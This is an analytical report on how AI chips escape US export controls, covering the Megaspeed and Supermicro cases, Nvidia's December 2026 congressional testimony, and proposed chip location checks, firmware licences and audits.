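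BIS has more leverage over reluctant buyers than Commerce had in 1998. Under an October 2022 policy, it can put companies on a public list if they or their government delay a check for too long. Kurland (2024), then a senior enforcement official at BIS, testified that the agency had listed 31 parties in China for this reason in 2023. The threat works only on buyers who appear in export records. If a company in Shenzhen bought smuggled servers, BIS has no declared shipment to check.

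Peters (2026), the assistant secretary for export enforcement, told a House subcommittee in February that resources were "spread thin". His division received $87 million in fiscal 2025. The staffing request for fiscal 2027 would double the export-control workforce to 1,077 positions, which implies that BIS now has a little over 500 people on this work. The request includes 370 more enforcement agents, according to the Compliance Podcast Network's *BIS's New Enforcement KPI*. Most of them would presumably work on investigations in the United States, so the number of overseas checks may grow more slowly than the staff.

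### What companies learn by screening and visiting

A company's own checks usually start with documents. Staff compare the names of the buyer and its owners with government blacklists, ask where the machines will go, and check that the site has enough space and electricity for them. If the order is large or something looks odd, they may visit.

Nvidia can carry out such checks on buyers it doesn't sell to directly. Its general counsel, Tim Teter, told House investigators on 2 December 2026 that Nvidia had blocked several prospective deals involving Supermicro after looking into who would get the servers, according to Bot Mutiny's *Nvidia Lawyer Says He Told Huang Right Away About Megaspeed Sales Block* (2026). Nvidia also tried to verify the supposed user in the Thai case, and the sale fell through.

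Makers of cheaper chips have faced similar questions. In September 2024 the majority staff of the Senate's Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations criticised AMD, Analog Devices, Intel and Texas Instruments for weak oversight of their distributors. The companies' parts had repeatedly been found in Russian weapons. A maker of parts that cost a few dollars can't visit every user, but it can audit its distributors, since there are far fewer of them.

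An inspection can also mislead the company that conducts it. When Supermicro's auditors inspected a warehouse in August 2025, the defendants had allegedly filled it with dummy servers. If so, the inspection gave the auditors more reason to trust the customer. To detect the dummies, they would have needed to switch machines on, or compare the serial numbers inside them with shipping records, at every site at about the same time.

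Nvidia's staff visited Megaspeed's sites as well, and their count was about 50,000 chips short of the company's reported imports. Huang testified that Megaspeed wouldn't let Nvidia's compliance staff inspect certain boxes, and that Teter then put the company on Nvidia's no-sell list (Forlini, 2026, *Jensen Huang says Nvidia blacklisted Megaspeed because it wouldn't open some boxes*).

Nvidia dates the block to June 2025. Forlini gives July and Bot Mutiny gives October, but Nvidia should know its own records best, and a senator also used the June date at the hearing.

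A closed box proves little, since it might have been empty or held another customer's equipment. But a supplier doesn't need as much proof as a prosecutor, because it can refuse to sell to a customer it merely doubts. This is a maker's main advantage over the government, and Nvidia used it here.

Bloomberg found that Megaspeed imported $787 million worth of Nvidia chips after the block, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *Megaspeed imported $787m of Nvidia chips after the 2025 ban*. That is close to the $804 million price of the GB300 modules that Megaspeed's Malaysian subsidiary ordered from Aivres, though these may be different goods. A server maker that had already bought the chips could have delivered them without any new sale by Nvidia. To make the block effective, Nvidia would have had to get every server maker to honour it, perhaps by threatening to cut off their supply.

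### The hearing of 3 December 2026

Huang told the Senate Banking Committee that he believed people were smuggling computers containing Nvidia's chips, and that he regretted it. In his written *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026), he said he had come to see that "no company alone can stop smuggling" and that industry and government had to work together. He did not believe Nvidia had sold restricted chips to any customer it thought was diverting them. He listed new measures, including a chief compliance officer, a vice-president of global intelligence, a board committee on export controls and a software tool called Fleet Intelligence.

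Huang said the leakage probably came from Nvidia's "customer's customer's customer", Oreskovic reported. He had "great confidence" that Nvidia's own customers did not send chips to China, according to CBS News.

The Supermicro case fits this account only in part. Nvidia sold to Supermicro, which sold to Company-1, which allegedly supplied buyers in China, three sales away from Nvidia. But prosecutors say that a Supermicro co-founder, who was also a director, helped arrange the scheme, so the diversion allegedly began with someone at Nvidia's direct customer. To detect it, Nvidia would have had to find out what he was allegedly hiding from his own company's compliance staff, which is hard, but a different problem from keeping track of distant resellers.

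Senators of both parties argued that Nvidia had been warned and had a financial interest in not looking too closely. In opening remarks, Elizabeth Warren, the committee's senior Democrat, accused Huang of spending years raising profits at the expense of national security (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). She also said he had lied about diversion. Mollman reported Huang's reply that his earlier statements were not lies because he believed Megaspeed had not diverted chips. Pete Ricketts, a Republican, questioned Huang's credibility and wanted the committee to subpoena members of Nvidia's board (Mollman and Feldman, 2026, *Jensen Huang hearing*).

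The senators had several facts on their side:

- The US government had been investigating possible diversion through Megaspeed since May 2024. In May 2025 it asked Nvidia for records of its direct and indirect sales to the company. That was the month in which Huang said publicly that there was no evidence of diversion.
- Huang had told two House committees on 1 December that he didn't know, or couldn't recall, how many chips Nvidia had sold to Megaspeed, what checks it had made or why it had stopped selling. Gioino (2026), in *‘Troubling and potentially telling’*, took this from a summary by the House committee's Republican majority.
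- Huang also told the House committees that he had learned of the block "quite a bit later". Teter testified the next day that he had told Huang "right away", according to Inquisitr's *Nvidia general counsel says he told Jensen Huang 'right away'* (2026).
- Megaspeed was one of Nvidia's largest customers in the region, as Forlini noted.

Nvidia's staff were assessing Megaspeed as a customer between late 2024 and about the end of 2025. Alice Huang led the company until 2025.

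Some of these facts are weaker evidence than they appear. A chief executive may well not know how his staff checked one customer, and a company doesn't learn from a request for records what investigators suspect. The conflict with Teter is about when Huang knew, and Nvidia had blocked Megaspeed in any case. Nobody at the hearing produced a document showing that Nvidia had sold chips to a customer it believed was smuggling them.

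Nvidia's defence is that the government never formally warned it. BIS can add a company to the Entity List, or send a supplier an "is informed" letter, which says that sales to a named customer need a licence. A spokesperson told the *Financial Times* that BIS had done neither in Megaspeed's case when Nvidia blocked the company. The Commerce Department didn't put Megaspeed and six affiliates on the Entity List until November 2026 (Stanciuc, 2026, *US blacklists Megaspeed*), 17 months after Nvidia's block and two and a half years after the investigation began. Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the House Foreign Affairs Committee, asked why the administration hadn't told Nvidia about its concerns.

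### Unable to know, or too little reason to find out

The argument that makers cannot investigate their customers is strongest for small buyers. Suppose a thorough investigation of one customer, including visits, costs $1 million. For a customer buying two servers, that is about the price of the machines. Thousands of buyers are this small, and many deal only with a local reseller. Goodman and colleagues had this kind of dealer network in mind when they called some computers uncontrollable.

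For a customer like Megaspeed, which imported $4.6 billion worth of Nvidia hardware, the same investigation would cost about 0.02 per cent of the purchases. Nvidia could afford to send people to every site and keep them there. If Nvidia did not investigate, cost can't be the reason, though an investigation could still have failed to uncover the truth.

A seller keeps the revenue if its staff find nothing suspicious about a customer. If they do find something, it has to give up the sale or ship with evidence of its own knowledge on file. The law tries to correct this incentive not to look by treating deliberate avoidance of the facts as knowledge, but prosecutors have to prove that the avoidance was deliberate. Peters told Congress that the civil penalties were too low to create a culture of compliance. The maximum is twice the value of a transaction or about $374,000, whichever is higher.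 Peters runs the division that investigates violations, so he has an interest in asking for higher penalties, but his point is plausible for a seller who thinks that BIS will probably never find the violation.

Comparing sellers who considered the same customer is a better test of what makers can learn than the arguments at the hearing. In the Chelyabinsk case, Hewlett-Packard and IBM applied for licences and Silicon Graphics didn't, so its ignorance about the customer was avoidable.

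Something similar seems to have happened with Megaspeed. Supermicro says it blocked the company in February 2025, about four months before Nvidia did, so an ordinary compliance department had enough information to refuse Megaspeed by then. Nvidia may not have had the same information, since Megaspeed would have filled in different forms for each company. But Nvidia is a more powerful partner than Supermicro, and it could have asked its server makers which customers they had turned away.

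Nvidia has also shown that it can set conditions further down the chain when it wants to. In November 2026, it imposed its quota for non-Chinese customers on overseas partners, while Congress was investigating and a new rule on remote access was about to take effect. Nvidia relied on leverage it had held over its partners for years, not on any new invention.

The government's own record is the best evidence that Nvidia could not easily have detected a problem with Megaspeed. Investigators with legal powers that Nvidia lacks looked at the company for two and a half years before Commerce blacklisted it, and officials would presumably have acted sooner if the evidence had been obvious. When Warren asked Huang whether anyone in the federal government had questioned him about chip smuggling, he answered, "Not that I recall". But the delay may have had more to do with decisions in Washington than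 with a lack of evidence, since the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, has blamed the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, for not blacklisting Megaspeed earlier. Companies may also be getting less help from the government than they used to. *Mind the Gap* (Powers, 2026) describes a Commerce Department that stresses enforcement and engages less with industry.

When Nvidia lacks information about small resellers, it is probably mostly because it can't get it, while weak incentives explain more of what it didn't know about Megaspeed. The Supermicro scheme is harder to classify because the conspirators allegedly worked so hard to deceive anyone who checked. Two large customers account for most of the computing power in Epoch AI's set of alleged cases, though that share may be too high because large cases are easier to discover. Even so, a policy that got makers to investigate their 50 largest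 indirect customers properly could cover much of the risk without requiring them to track every server.

### Evidence that would settle the dispute

Nvidia's internal records on Megaspeed are the most direct evidence. Tim Scott, the committee's Republican chairman, has asked for emails, compliance reports and notes of board meetings, and gave Huang until 10 December to confirm that staff had been told to gather them. If compliance staff raised doubts well before June 2025 and someone with a sales target overruled them, that would suggest that sales incentives drove the decision. If compliance staff asked for serial numbers and ownership records early on and got convincing answers, that would support Nvidia's claim that it couldn't have known. The records should also show whether Nvidia told server makers about the block, and when.

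Scott has also told Commerce to preserve its records and asked for a list of every "is informed" letter BIS has sent since January 2025. If BIS sent letters about other customers but none about Megaspeed, that would suggest it had a working way to warn companies and chose not to use it in this case.

Nvidia's behaviour over the next year will also be informative. It announced expanded export-control programmes on 30 November 2026, three days before the hearing (Dille 2026, *Nvidia announces expanded export control and national security programs*). If it now turns away many customers based on information it already held, it could have done so before. The comparison must exclude customers it catches with new software, because those cases don't show what it could have known in 2025.

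BIS could also test sellers, much as inspectors send under-age customers to buy alcohol. Its agents could place orders through shell companies with different warning signs, such as no website, a data centre without enough power, or a Chinese parent company two levels up the ownership chain. A seller that missed only the well-hidden signs could credibly claim it couldn't have known. That claim would be hard to defend if the seller stopped small orders but let through large ones with the same warning signs.

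## Technical means of checking or limiting chips after sale

Suppliers would depend less on what customers tell them if they could verify a chip's location, or if the chip stopped working for unauthorized users. Both methods let the maker keep some influence over a machine that somebody else owns. Sony and Nvidia have each tried this with consumer products, using software.

### The PlayStation 3 and the mining limiter

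When Sony launched the PlayStation 3 in 2006, owners could use it to run Linux, a free operating system that scientists often use. The console had a fast processor for its price, so some researchers built clusters of them. The US Air Force Research Laboratory in Rome, New York, was building a cluster of about 1,700 consoles for jobs such as processing radar images when Sony released an update in April 2010 that removed the Linux option. Sony said it removed the option for security reasons.

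The laboratory's consoles kept working because nobody there had to install the update. Owners who refused it lost online play and some newer games, which the laboratory didn't need. Replacing consoles was harder, and the laboratory told Ars Technica that those sent to Sony for repair came back unable to run Linux. It still finished the cluster later that year. Sony eventually paid to settle a class action by other owners. An update affects only the machines whose owners install it, so it works best on customers who still want something from the maker, and a firm running smuggled servers already does without Nvidia's support.

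In 2021, Nvidia released the GeForce RTX 3060 with a built-in limit on cryptocurrency mining, because miners were buying so many gaming cards that gamers couldn't find any. The card ran at about half speed when it detected Ethereum mining, then the most profitable kind on such cards. Nvidia enforced this limit through software and firmware, whereas its earlier ban on data-centre use was only a term of its driver licence. It soon added the limiter to other models and sold separate cards for miners.

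Nvidia accidentally weakened the limiter within a few weeks, and by May 2022 miners could download software that ran the cards at full speed. The limiter may still have deterred some buyers during the most profitable year for mining. But once one person had found a way around it, everyone else could use the same method for free, and the cards were cheap enough for many people to experiment on. The limiter was also technically difficult to get right, because it had to detect one kind of calculation and leave all others unaffected.

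### Measuring distance by signal delay

A chip's location can be checked without the maker restricting the chip. Each of Nvidia's recent accelerators contains a secret key that it can use to sign messages. Anyone with the matching public key can check the signature, but only the chip can produce it. To verify the chip's location, a computer at a known place, called a landmark server, sends it a random number. The chip signs the number and returns it, and the server measures how long this took. The number is new each time, so the owner can't reuse an old reply.

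Light travels through optical fibre at about 200,000 km per second, and the message has to go out and come back. If the round trip takes *t* seconds, the distance *d* between the server and the chip is therefore limited to

*d* ≤ 200,000 × *t* ÷ 2

If a reply takes 10 milliseconds, the chip is within 1,000 km of the server. For a server in Singapore, that rules out the Chinese island of Hainan, nearly 2,000 km away, and Shenzhen, about 2,600 km away. A reply from Shenzhen through fibre would take at least 26 milliseconds. The owner of a chip in Shenzhen couldn't get around this by putting another computer in Singapore, because that computer wouldn't have the key and would have to pass each message on to the chip.

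Strictly, the formula holds only for fibre. A radio signal travels at nearly 300,000 km per second, so a cautious inspector would take a 10-millisecond round trip to mean that the chip is at most 1,500 km away, which still rules out Hainan.

The reply doesn't show which country the chip is in, because Jakarta, southern Thailand and all of peninsular Malaysia are within 1,000 km of Singapore. A 10-millisecond reply to a server in Hanoi wouldn't even exclude China, since Guangzhou is about 800 km away. To exclude China, the reply would have to arrive within about 1.4 milliseconds, because the border is only about 140 km from Hanoi. That leaves very little time for network equipment and for the chip to sign the message.

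A slow reply by itself leaves a chip's location uncertain. If it takes 40 milliseconds to reach Singapore, the chip could be anywhere within 4,000 km. It could be in southern China, most of which is in range, or just across the strait in Malaysia on a congested or roundabout connection. Inspectors can repeat the test and keep the fastest reply, since delays can only make a chip look farther away than it is. They can also use several servers and see where the possible areas overlap.

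This method depends on the key staying secret and the server reporting accurate measurements. Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, warn that someone who took over a landmark server could falsify its measurements. They also note that a chip can't reply while it is in a crate or a warehouse, so the method wouldn't detect diversion in transit. In the alleged Supermicro scheme, the servers went to China before anyone had installed them.

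Requiring buyers to get every chip to reply within, say, 60 days of delivery would solve part of that problem, because diverted chips would show up as missing replies. A few honest owners' chips would also fail to reply because they had broken. Avellar and Grunewald cite a study of 1,056 A100s and H100s at the US National Center for Supercomputing Applications, where staff replaced about 0.45 per cent a year. At that rate, a year's failures would explain only about 1 per cent of the gap between Megaspeed's reported imports and Nvidia's count.

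### What exists so far

Avellar and Grunewald report that engineers have already built a rudimentary version of delay-based location verification for the H100. They estimate that developing the firmware for wider use would cost under $1 million, and that running the landmark servers would cost $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year. Ansari's *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) draws on the same earlier report by Brass and Aarne but gives a total of less than $1 million over several years. The difference hardly matters to Nvidia, since even $12.5 million is the price of about 40 eight-chip servers.

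In December 2025 Nvidia announced Fleet Intelligence, a tool for monitoring the condition of chips across a customer's data centres. Nvidia confirmed to Reuters that the tool could indicate which country the chips were in, but wouldn't elaborate on whether it could prevent smuggling, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Rep. Foster Chip-Tracking Mandates Were Feasible, Report Says* (2026). Nvidia planned to estimate the chips' location from the delay in their communication with its servers, starting with Blackwell chips.

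Fleet Intelligence is optional software that customers install on their own machines. *5G CATS* (Rajaraman, Ladd and colleagues, 2026) notes that they can also disable or remove it. A smuggler's customer would not install it. The software could still help if Nvidia required it for large orders, because honest buyers could then show where their chips were and Nvidia could question the other buyers.

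Ansari reviewed 20 proposed mechanisms for governing AI hardware and graded how close each was to use. Software location checks were graded "near-term", meaning they need engineering work but no basic research. Tamper-resistant location checks built into the chip still need research and development, as do off-switches. Ansari based the grades on engineers' published work and didn't test any hardware, so the grades don't show how well the mechanisms would stand up to smugglers.

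### Audits and return requests

Avellar and Grunewald rated ten methods that the government or exporters could introduce in about a year, from checking shipping documents to auditing how much computing power a cloud company provides to each customer. They rated three "high" for effectiveness: on-site inspections, delay-based location checks and random return requests. The ratings are the researchers' judgements, and only inspections have a track record in export control.

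Periodic audits need no change to the chips, but they have the weaknesses that the Supermicro case exposed. Avellar and Grunewald suggest that inspectors confirm serial numbers by switching on a sample of chips and having them sign a message, which a dummy server couldn't do. Video inspections would cost less, but the researchers worry that a site could replace the camera feed with a convincing AI-generated one, so they would have the inspector give staff unpredictable instructions, such as opening a particular rack or holding up a code.

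Under a system of return requests, BIS would pick chips at random from a register, and each owner would have 24 to 48 hours to ship the chosen chip to a nearby US embassy or consulate. Staff there would check it and send it back. The short deadline is meant to make it hard to fetch a chip from another country in time. By the earlier sampling calculation, a few hundred requests would probably reveal whether even 1 per cent of the stock was missing.

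Nobody has tried this with AI chips. It would need a register that doesn't exist, secure storage at embassies and staff who can spot a swapped serial number. It would also be harder with Nvidia's newer racks. An owner can remove a single H100 module from a server, but the accelerators in those racks share larger boards, so the owner would have to send several expensive parts at once. Avellar and Grunewald propose that BIS lend replacements, which it would need to keep in stock.

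### Firmware licences that expire

An audit can reveal that a chip is missing, but the chip goes on working for whoever has it. Petrie (2024), in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using a Firmware-Based Design*, set out a way to stop it. The chip would need a digital licence, which is a small file signed by a regulator, and it would work like this:

1. When the chip starts, its firmware looks for a licence that carries the chip's own identity number and a valid signature, and that the chip hasn't used before.
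2. If there is no such licence, the chip refuses to calculate anything and requests one.
3. If there is one, the chip records that it has used it and adds the licence's allowance to a meter.
4. The meter counts down as the chip runs. At zero the chip stops and looks for another licence.

Petrie measured the allowance in clock cycles, the regular ticks that pace a processor's work, and gave 10¹⁵ as an example. At about 1.8 billion cycles per second, an H100 would use that up in six and a half days. A smuggled chip would stop within about a week of its last licence, unless its owner had saved spare licences. The regulator would only have to stop issuing licences for chips that an inspection had found missing, and wouldn't need to know where they were.

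In 2024 Petrie thought that a working demonstration would take about three months and a sturdier version six, with chips in use within a year. A more secure version built into the hardware would take two to four years. Judging by Nvidia's documentation, the H100 appeared to have the necessary features already, such as a check that stops it from loading firmware Nvidia hasn't signed. In 2026 Ansari still listed hardware off-switches among designs without a working prototype, and no accelerator on the market is known to need a government licence to run.

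Suppliers have made customers pay or apply to unlock hardware before. Intel has sold server processors with features that customers could activate later, and Nvidia's virtual-GPU software slows down without a licence. But most customers for those products are companies that want to stay on good terms with the supplier. An export licence would have to work against owners who physically hold the chip and have a strong reason to defeat the licence. Petrie accepted that the firmware design was open to physical attack, but argued that such attacks might need costly equipment and be hard to repeat on thousands of chips.

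Software flaws would be a more familiar danger. Petrie warned that if the maker released one faulty version of the firmware, chips that could still run it might escape the limit indefinitely. Nvidia made much the same kind of mistake with its mining limiter. Petrie also noted that an export licence has one advantage over the limiter, because it only has to turn a chip on or off, not work out what the owner is calculating.

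Chips that Nvidia has already sold present the same problem as the Air Force's consoles. Petrie suggested making the firmware update a condition of the warranty or of future chip purchases. That should persuade a large cloud company, but it gives no reason to update to someone who has no warranty and buys through brokers. It would not affect the several hundred thousand chips probably already in China.

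### A mobile-network radio inside the package

In November 2026, Rajaraman and colleagues published a design that combines a location check with an expiring permit. They would put a 5G mobile radio, the signing circuits and a lock inside the same sealed package as the accelerator. A licensed mobile operator would run a small private network at each approved data centre. The chip would reply over that network to a verifier, and for each reply that arrived in time it would receive a "lease", a short-term permit to keep calculating. If the owner moved the chip or blocked the radio, the lease would run out and the chip would stop.

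Using its own radio matters because honest replies don't all take the same time. On the ordinary internet they pass through the owner's computer and a series of routers, each of which adds a varying delay. The verifier has to accept slow honest replies, and that gives a smuggler room to hide. Call the limit *T* and the fastest honest reply *T*₀, both in seconds. A chip somewhere else could pass the test over an extra stretch of fibre of up to

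200,000 × (*T* − *T*₀) ÷ 2 km

In the researchers' simulation, the fastest honest reply took 3.11 milliseconds and they set the limit at 5.72, which left room for about 260 km of fibre. The verifier rejected 27 per cent of replies from a chip 150 km away and all replies from one 300 km away. With the settings that public 5G networks normally use, the margin exceeded 3,900 km, and the verifier did not reject every reply until the chip was 2,000 km away.

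The simulation also showed why an automatic lock is risky. The researchers set the time limit so that about one honest reply in a thousand would be late. In an earlier design, which worked over power lines, a chip that failed a check permanently lost its key. When the researchers applied that rule to 20 honest chips, 11 locked themselves within 1,000 checks, or about six weeks at one check an hour. With leases, a late reply stopped an honest chip only until the next check, and the verifier flagged a chip as suspicious only after nine failures in 1,000.

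Nobody has built any of this. The simulated network served a single chip with no other traffic, whereas a real one might serve thousands. The researchers didn't simulate the comparison with the mobile operator's records, which is supposed to catch a fake network, and they tested the leases only by replaying simulated reply times. Nvidia would have to redesign the package, so the scheme couldn't cover any existing chip. Its precision would be unnecessary in much of South-East Asia. In Singapore, for example, a nearby landmark server can show that a chip isn't in China even if the location estimate is off by 1,000 km. The extra precision would be most useful near a border, as in Hanoi.

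| Design | What it could do | What engineers have built or measured | What remains a proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signal delay | Show that a chip is within a certain distance | Rudimentary H100 version; Nvidia's optional software | A compulsory check with independent servers |
| Periodic audits | Show which chips are at a site | In use | Accredited private auditors; signed replies from sampled chips |
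| Random returns | Show that a chosen chip is in or near the country | Nothing | The register, the deadline and the embassy checks |
| Firmware licences | Stop a chip that has no current licence | Some of the security features they need | The licensing system itself |
| 5G leases | Limit where a chip can run, and stop it elsewhere | Reply times, in simulation | The radio package, the private networks and the operator's records |

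### Location and use

Even a perfect location check would miss some of what export controls now forbid. If a Malaysian data centre rents its servers to a company in Beijing, the check will correctly place the chips in Malaysia. Much of Megaspeed's business with Chinese firms seems to have consisted of such rentals. To detect them, BIS would need the cloud company's customer records, and Avellar and Grunewald rate audits of those records as only moderately effective.

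Expiring licences and 5G leases can control use only by stopping all of a chip's work. Neither design can detect whether the chip is running a weather forecast or a weapons simulation, so a customer with a valid licence could run either.

Ansari cites classifiers that recognised AI training from outside with 95 per cent accuracy, using signs such as power consumption and network traffic. The operators in those tests weren't trying to disguise their work, and nobody has systematically tested the method against operators who are. Identifying a job as AI training also doesn't show whether the model is meant for customer service or for a missile. A meter on the chip that counted its calculations would help to enforce a limit on the total, but it couldn't distinguish a lawful job from an unlawful one of the same size. Ansari quotes an estimate that such meters would take 18 months to four years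 to develop and another four years to become widespread.

Location checks are best suited to ordinary smuggling, in which somebody moves the machine. They would do nothing about rentals and little about Jetson modules in drones, which often run without a network connection.

### Nvidia, Beijing and the chip industry

Nvidia has opposed off-switches. In August 2025 its chief security officer, David Reber, wrote that its chips had no kill switches or back doors and shouldn't have any. He argued mainly that a hidden way to disable chips would be a permanent weakness that criminals and hostile states could find, and also that it would make companies trust American hardware less.

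The security argument is serious. Under Petrie's scheme, anyone who stole the regulator's signing key could issue licences at will, and a regulator that stopped issuing them, by choice or by accident, could shut down lawful data centres around the world. Petrie suggested requiring signatures from several regulators, which makes a stolen key less useful but gives each regulator more ways to cause a delay. The argument is much weaker against a location check, which gives nobody the power to turn anything off. Nvidia accepted this distinction in practice when it announced Fleet Intelligence four months after Reber's article.

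China's government has objected to both tracking chips and disabling them after sale. At the end of July 2025, its internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged security risks in the H20, a chip that the US government had just allowed Nvidia to sell in China again. The regulator cited American politicians' calls for tracking in exported chips and claims that the technology to locate and disable chips was mature. Nvidia denied that its chips had any back doors. The Chinese government then discouraged companies from buying the H20.

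Beijing also had an industrial reason to turn buyers away from American chips, since it wants them to use Chinese ones. But its objection shows that tracking can reduce Nvidia's lawful sales, because buyers who worry about a hidden switch can't easily confirm that there isn't one. Other governments may object too. Ansari considers remote disabling "speculative" on political grounds, because many countries wouldn't accept a foreign power being able to turn off their computers.

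The industry says publicly that compulsory tracking might not work. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include Nvidia, called the proposed requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman from Illinois and a cosponsor of the tracking bill, gave a different account to MIT Technology Review in November. According to Newsroom America's summary of the interview, Foster said Nvidia's representatives had told him in technical discussions that they could of course do it, but had never put this in writing. Nvidia did not respond to the magazine's questions.

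Foster supports the bill and was recalling a private conversation, so his account is weak evidence on its own, but it is consistent with the H100 prototype and Nvidia's own announcement. Nvidia can probably estimate the location of a cooperative customer's chips now. The association may also be right about the harder task, because nobody has shown that a compulsory system would work against owners trying to deceive it. The association represents other chip makers too, and their products may lack the H100's security features.

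### The Chip Security Act and the defence bill

Congress may soon require some form of check. Bill Huizenga, a Republican from Michigan, introduced the Chip Security Act in the House in May 2025, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it unanimously on 26 March 2026 (*Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances Chip Security Act*, 2026). Within a year of the bill becoming law, the Commerce Department would have to require a "chip security mechanism" on every covered AI chip exported, re-exported or transferred within a foreign country. The mechanism would have to allow "reliable verification of whether the product has been illegally diverted".

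The Chip Security Act's "chip security mechanism" need not be in the chip. The original bill, reproduced in ETO AGORA's *Chip Security Act* (2025), already allowed for physical security as well as hardware, firmware and software. The committee's version, quoted in Rehman's *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (2026), lists periodic on-site audits and timing signals among the options from which Commerce would choose. Commerce could therefore comply by expanding a kind of inspection that BIS already does, without asking Nvidia to change anything.

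Rehman, who has no legal training, objects that audits on a regular schedule would give owners time to prepare. The criticism is fair, given how the Supermicro defendants allegedly used their time before an inspection. But the bill doesn't prevent surprise visits, so Commerce could require them in its rules. Rehman also notes that the 2025 version had shorter deadlines and suspects the industry got them extended. The version filed with the House Rules Committee (2026) in June kept the one-year limit.

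The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) estimates that the bill would cost the government $12 million between 2026 and 2031, if Congress provides the money. That is far less than the $450 million BIS has requested for a single year. The $12 million would pay for writing the rules and some supervision but not for thousands of inspections, so most of the work would fall on exporters and chip owners.

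By 9 December 2026 the bill was part of the House's final version of the defence policy bill, which Congress passes almost every year. On 3 December, the day of Huang's hearing, Tim Scott, the Republican chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, had endorsed it and related measures for the first time, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). Congress hadn't yet passed the defence bill but was on course to do so within days, Bloomberg reported in The Business Times' *New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing* (2026). In 2025, Nvidia led a successful lobbying effort, with White House backing, to remove a different chip measure, the Gain AI Act, from that year's defence bill.

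Two other export bills are in the package. The Match Act covers chipmaking equipment, such as the machines sold by the Dutch firm ASML. The AI Overwatch Act, led in the Senate by the Republican Jim Banks, would block sales of Blackwell-class chips to China and other countries of concern for at least 18 months. BIS already presumes that it will refuse licences for chips that powerful, so the bill would mainly stop the administration from changing that policy. If the final law keeps both periods and starts them together, the ban would last at least six months past Commerce's deadline for requiring checks on exported chips.

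## What smuggled and rented chips do to the aims of export control

The harm from leakage depends on what the controls are for. The US government has had two main aims. The first is to keep particular users, such as weapons laboratories and military cyber units, from getting computers that would help them. The second is to limit China's total computing power, and therefore the quality and reach of Chinese AI. *Understanding the Biden Administration's Updated Export Controls*, published by the Washington think tank CSIS, lists the second aim, restricting China's access to "the future of AI", first among the reasons for the October 2022 rules. Morrison Foerster likewise describes the rules as part of an effort to limit the computing power that Chinese companies can use to develop frontier models, for civilian as well as military purposes.

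### Why a few dozen chips matter for only one aim

The Chinese military purchase notices for password cracking and signals research listed about 48 chips in total. If the chips arrived, both units could do their work, and the controls failed to prevent those uses. But 16 H100s and 32 A100s have the computing power of only about 26 H100s, roughly 0.001 per cent of the 2.8 million H100-equivalents that ChinaTalk estimated Chinese companies could use.

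The same difference would appear with much better enforcement. If governments had stopped 99 per cent of the 660,000 H100-equivalents in Epoch AI's median estimate of smuggling, the remaining 6,600 would still have been enough to give 400 laboratories 16 H100s each. But China would have had nearly a third less computing power, a great success for the second aim.

Controls can still delay a military buyer, as the Jiangnan Institute's cancelled tenders showed, but they seldom stop a determined one permanently. CSIS's *Insight into the U.S. Semiconductor Export Controls Update* mentions China's top nuclear weapons laboratory among the blacklisted organisations that had got round the rules. *Blacklisted Chinese universities procured Nvidia chips, records show* (Yang, 2026) reported more such purchases in November.

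The two aims are connected, because an army can run a model on a few chips after somebody else has trained it on thousands. If a shortage of computing power makes Chinese models worse, the Chinese army gets worse models. The connection weakens when developers publish their models, because a military unit can then download the best of them, whoever trained it.

### Tencent's model and the argument that controls are futile

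*Whack-a-Chip* (Gupta, Walker and Reddie, 2024) argues that controls based on hardware performance don't work. Its main example is Hunyuan-Large, a language model that the Chinese company Tencent released in November 2024. Tencent said it had trained the model on H20s, which Nvidia could then sell to China without a licence. The model matched or beat leading open models of the time, such as Meta's Llama 3.1, on several tests.

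Tencent's engineers used software to get more out of weak hardware. They divided the model into many "experts", only a few of which process any one word. They did much of the arithmetic with 16-bit numbers instead of 32-bit ones, which can make training up to 2.5 times as fast. They also spread the model across many chips in a way that reduced the time spent waiting for data.

Gupta and colleagues checked what they could of the hardware from Tencent's published code. The code used a communications library that runs only on Nvidia chips, a number format that Nvidia introduced with the A100 generation, and a direct link between chips that Nvidia reserves for its data-centre products. These features rule out AMD chips and gaming cards, but they don't distinguish an H20 from an H100. The evidence for the H20 is Tencent's statement, and a company with smuggled H100s would have a reason to name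 the legal chip. However, Tencent had reported using A100s for an earlier model, so it doesn't seem to have been especially secretive.

The paper puts the H20 at three-quarters of an H100's performance, which is far too high for training, because training depends mainly on arithmetic speed. By Epoch AI's conversion, an H20 has about 15 per cent of an H100's speed, so Tencent would have needed six or seven H20s to replace each H100. This makes the engineering more impressive, but it also shows how much the controls cost Chinese buyers. China paid almost $18 billion for H20s with the arithmetic speed of 220,000 H100s, or about $82,000 per H100-equivalent, when smugglers were selling real H100s for around $50,000. This comparison slightly understates the H20's value, because its fast memory makes it worth more for running finished models.

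Hunyuan-Large is also better evidence that Washington set the limit too high than that no limit can work. CSIS's *Where the Chips Fall* similarly argues that when Washington wrote the first rule, it underestimated how far developers could get with large numbers of weaker chips. A lower limit would have covered the H20, which the government restricted for three months in 2025.

Whether better software defeats the controls depends on their aim. If a military job needs a fixed amount of computing power, each gain in efficiency lets a smaller, easier-to-smuggle batch of chips do it. But American developers can use the same techniques on better hardware, so efficiency alone doesn't remove their lead.

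Events since 2024 partly support Gupta and colleagues. Chinese companies have kept releasing strong models and getting restricted chips. But several have moved to Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips despite the controls, and by November 2026 dealers in Shenzhen were asking five or six times the American price for Blackwell servers. It would be hard to explain why anyone would pay that much if software could fully make up for weaker hardware.

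### How far controls limit China's total

Epoch AI's median estimate is that smuggled chips make up about 3 per cent of the world's AI computing power and about a third of the computing power inside China. If the true figure is near the top of Epoch AI's range, they make up more than half of the computing power inside China. After B300s were found in the network of state-owned China Telecom, Nvidia called chip smuggling "a drop in the bucket", according to Tom's Hardware's *Illegal Nvidia Blackwell Ultra B300 GPUs found inside state-owned China Telecom's network*. That is a fair description of the global share, but not of the share inside China.

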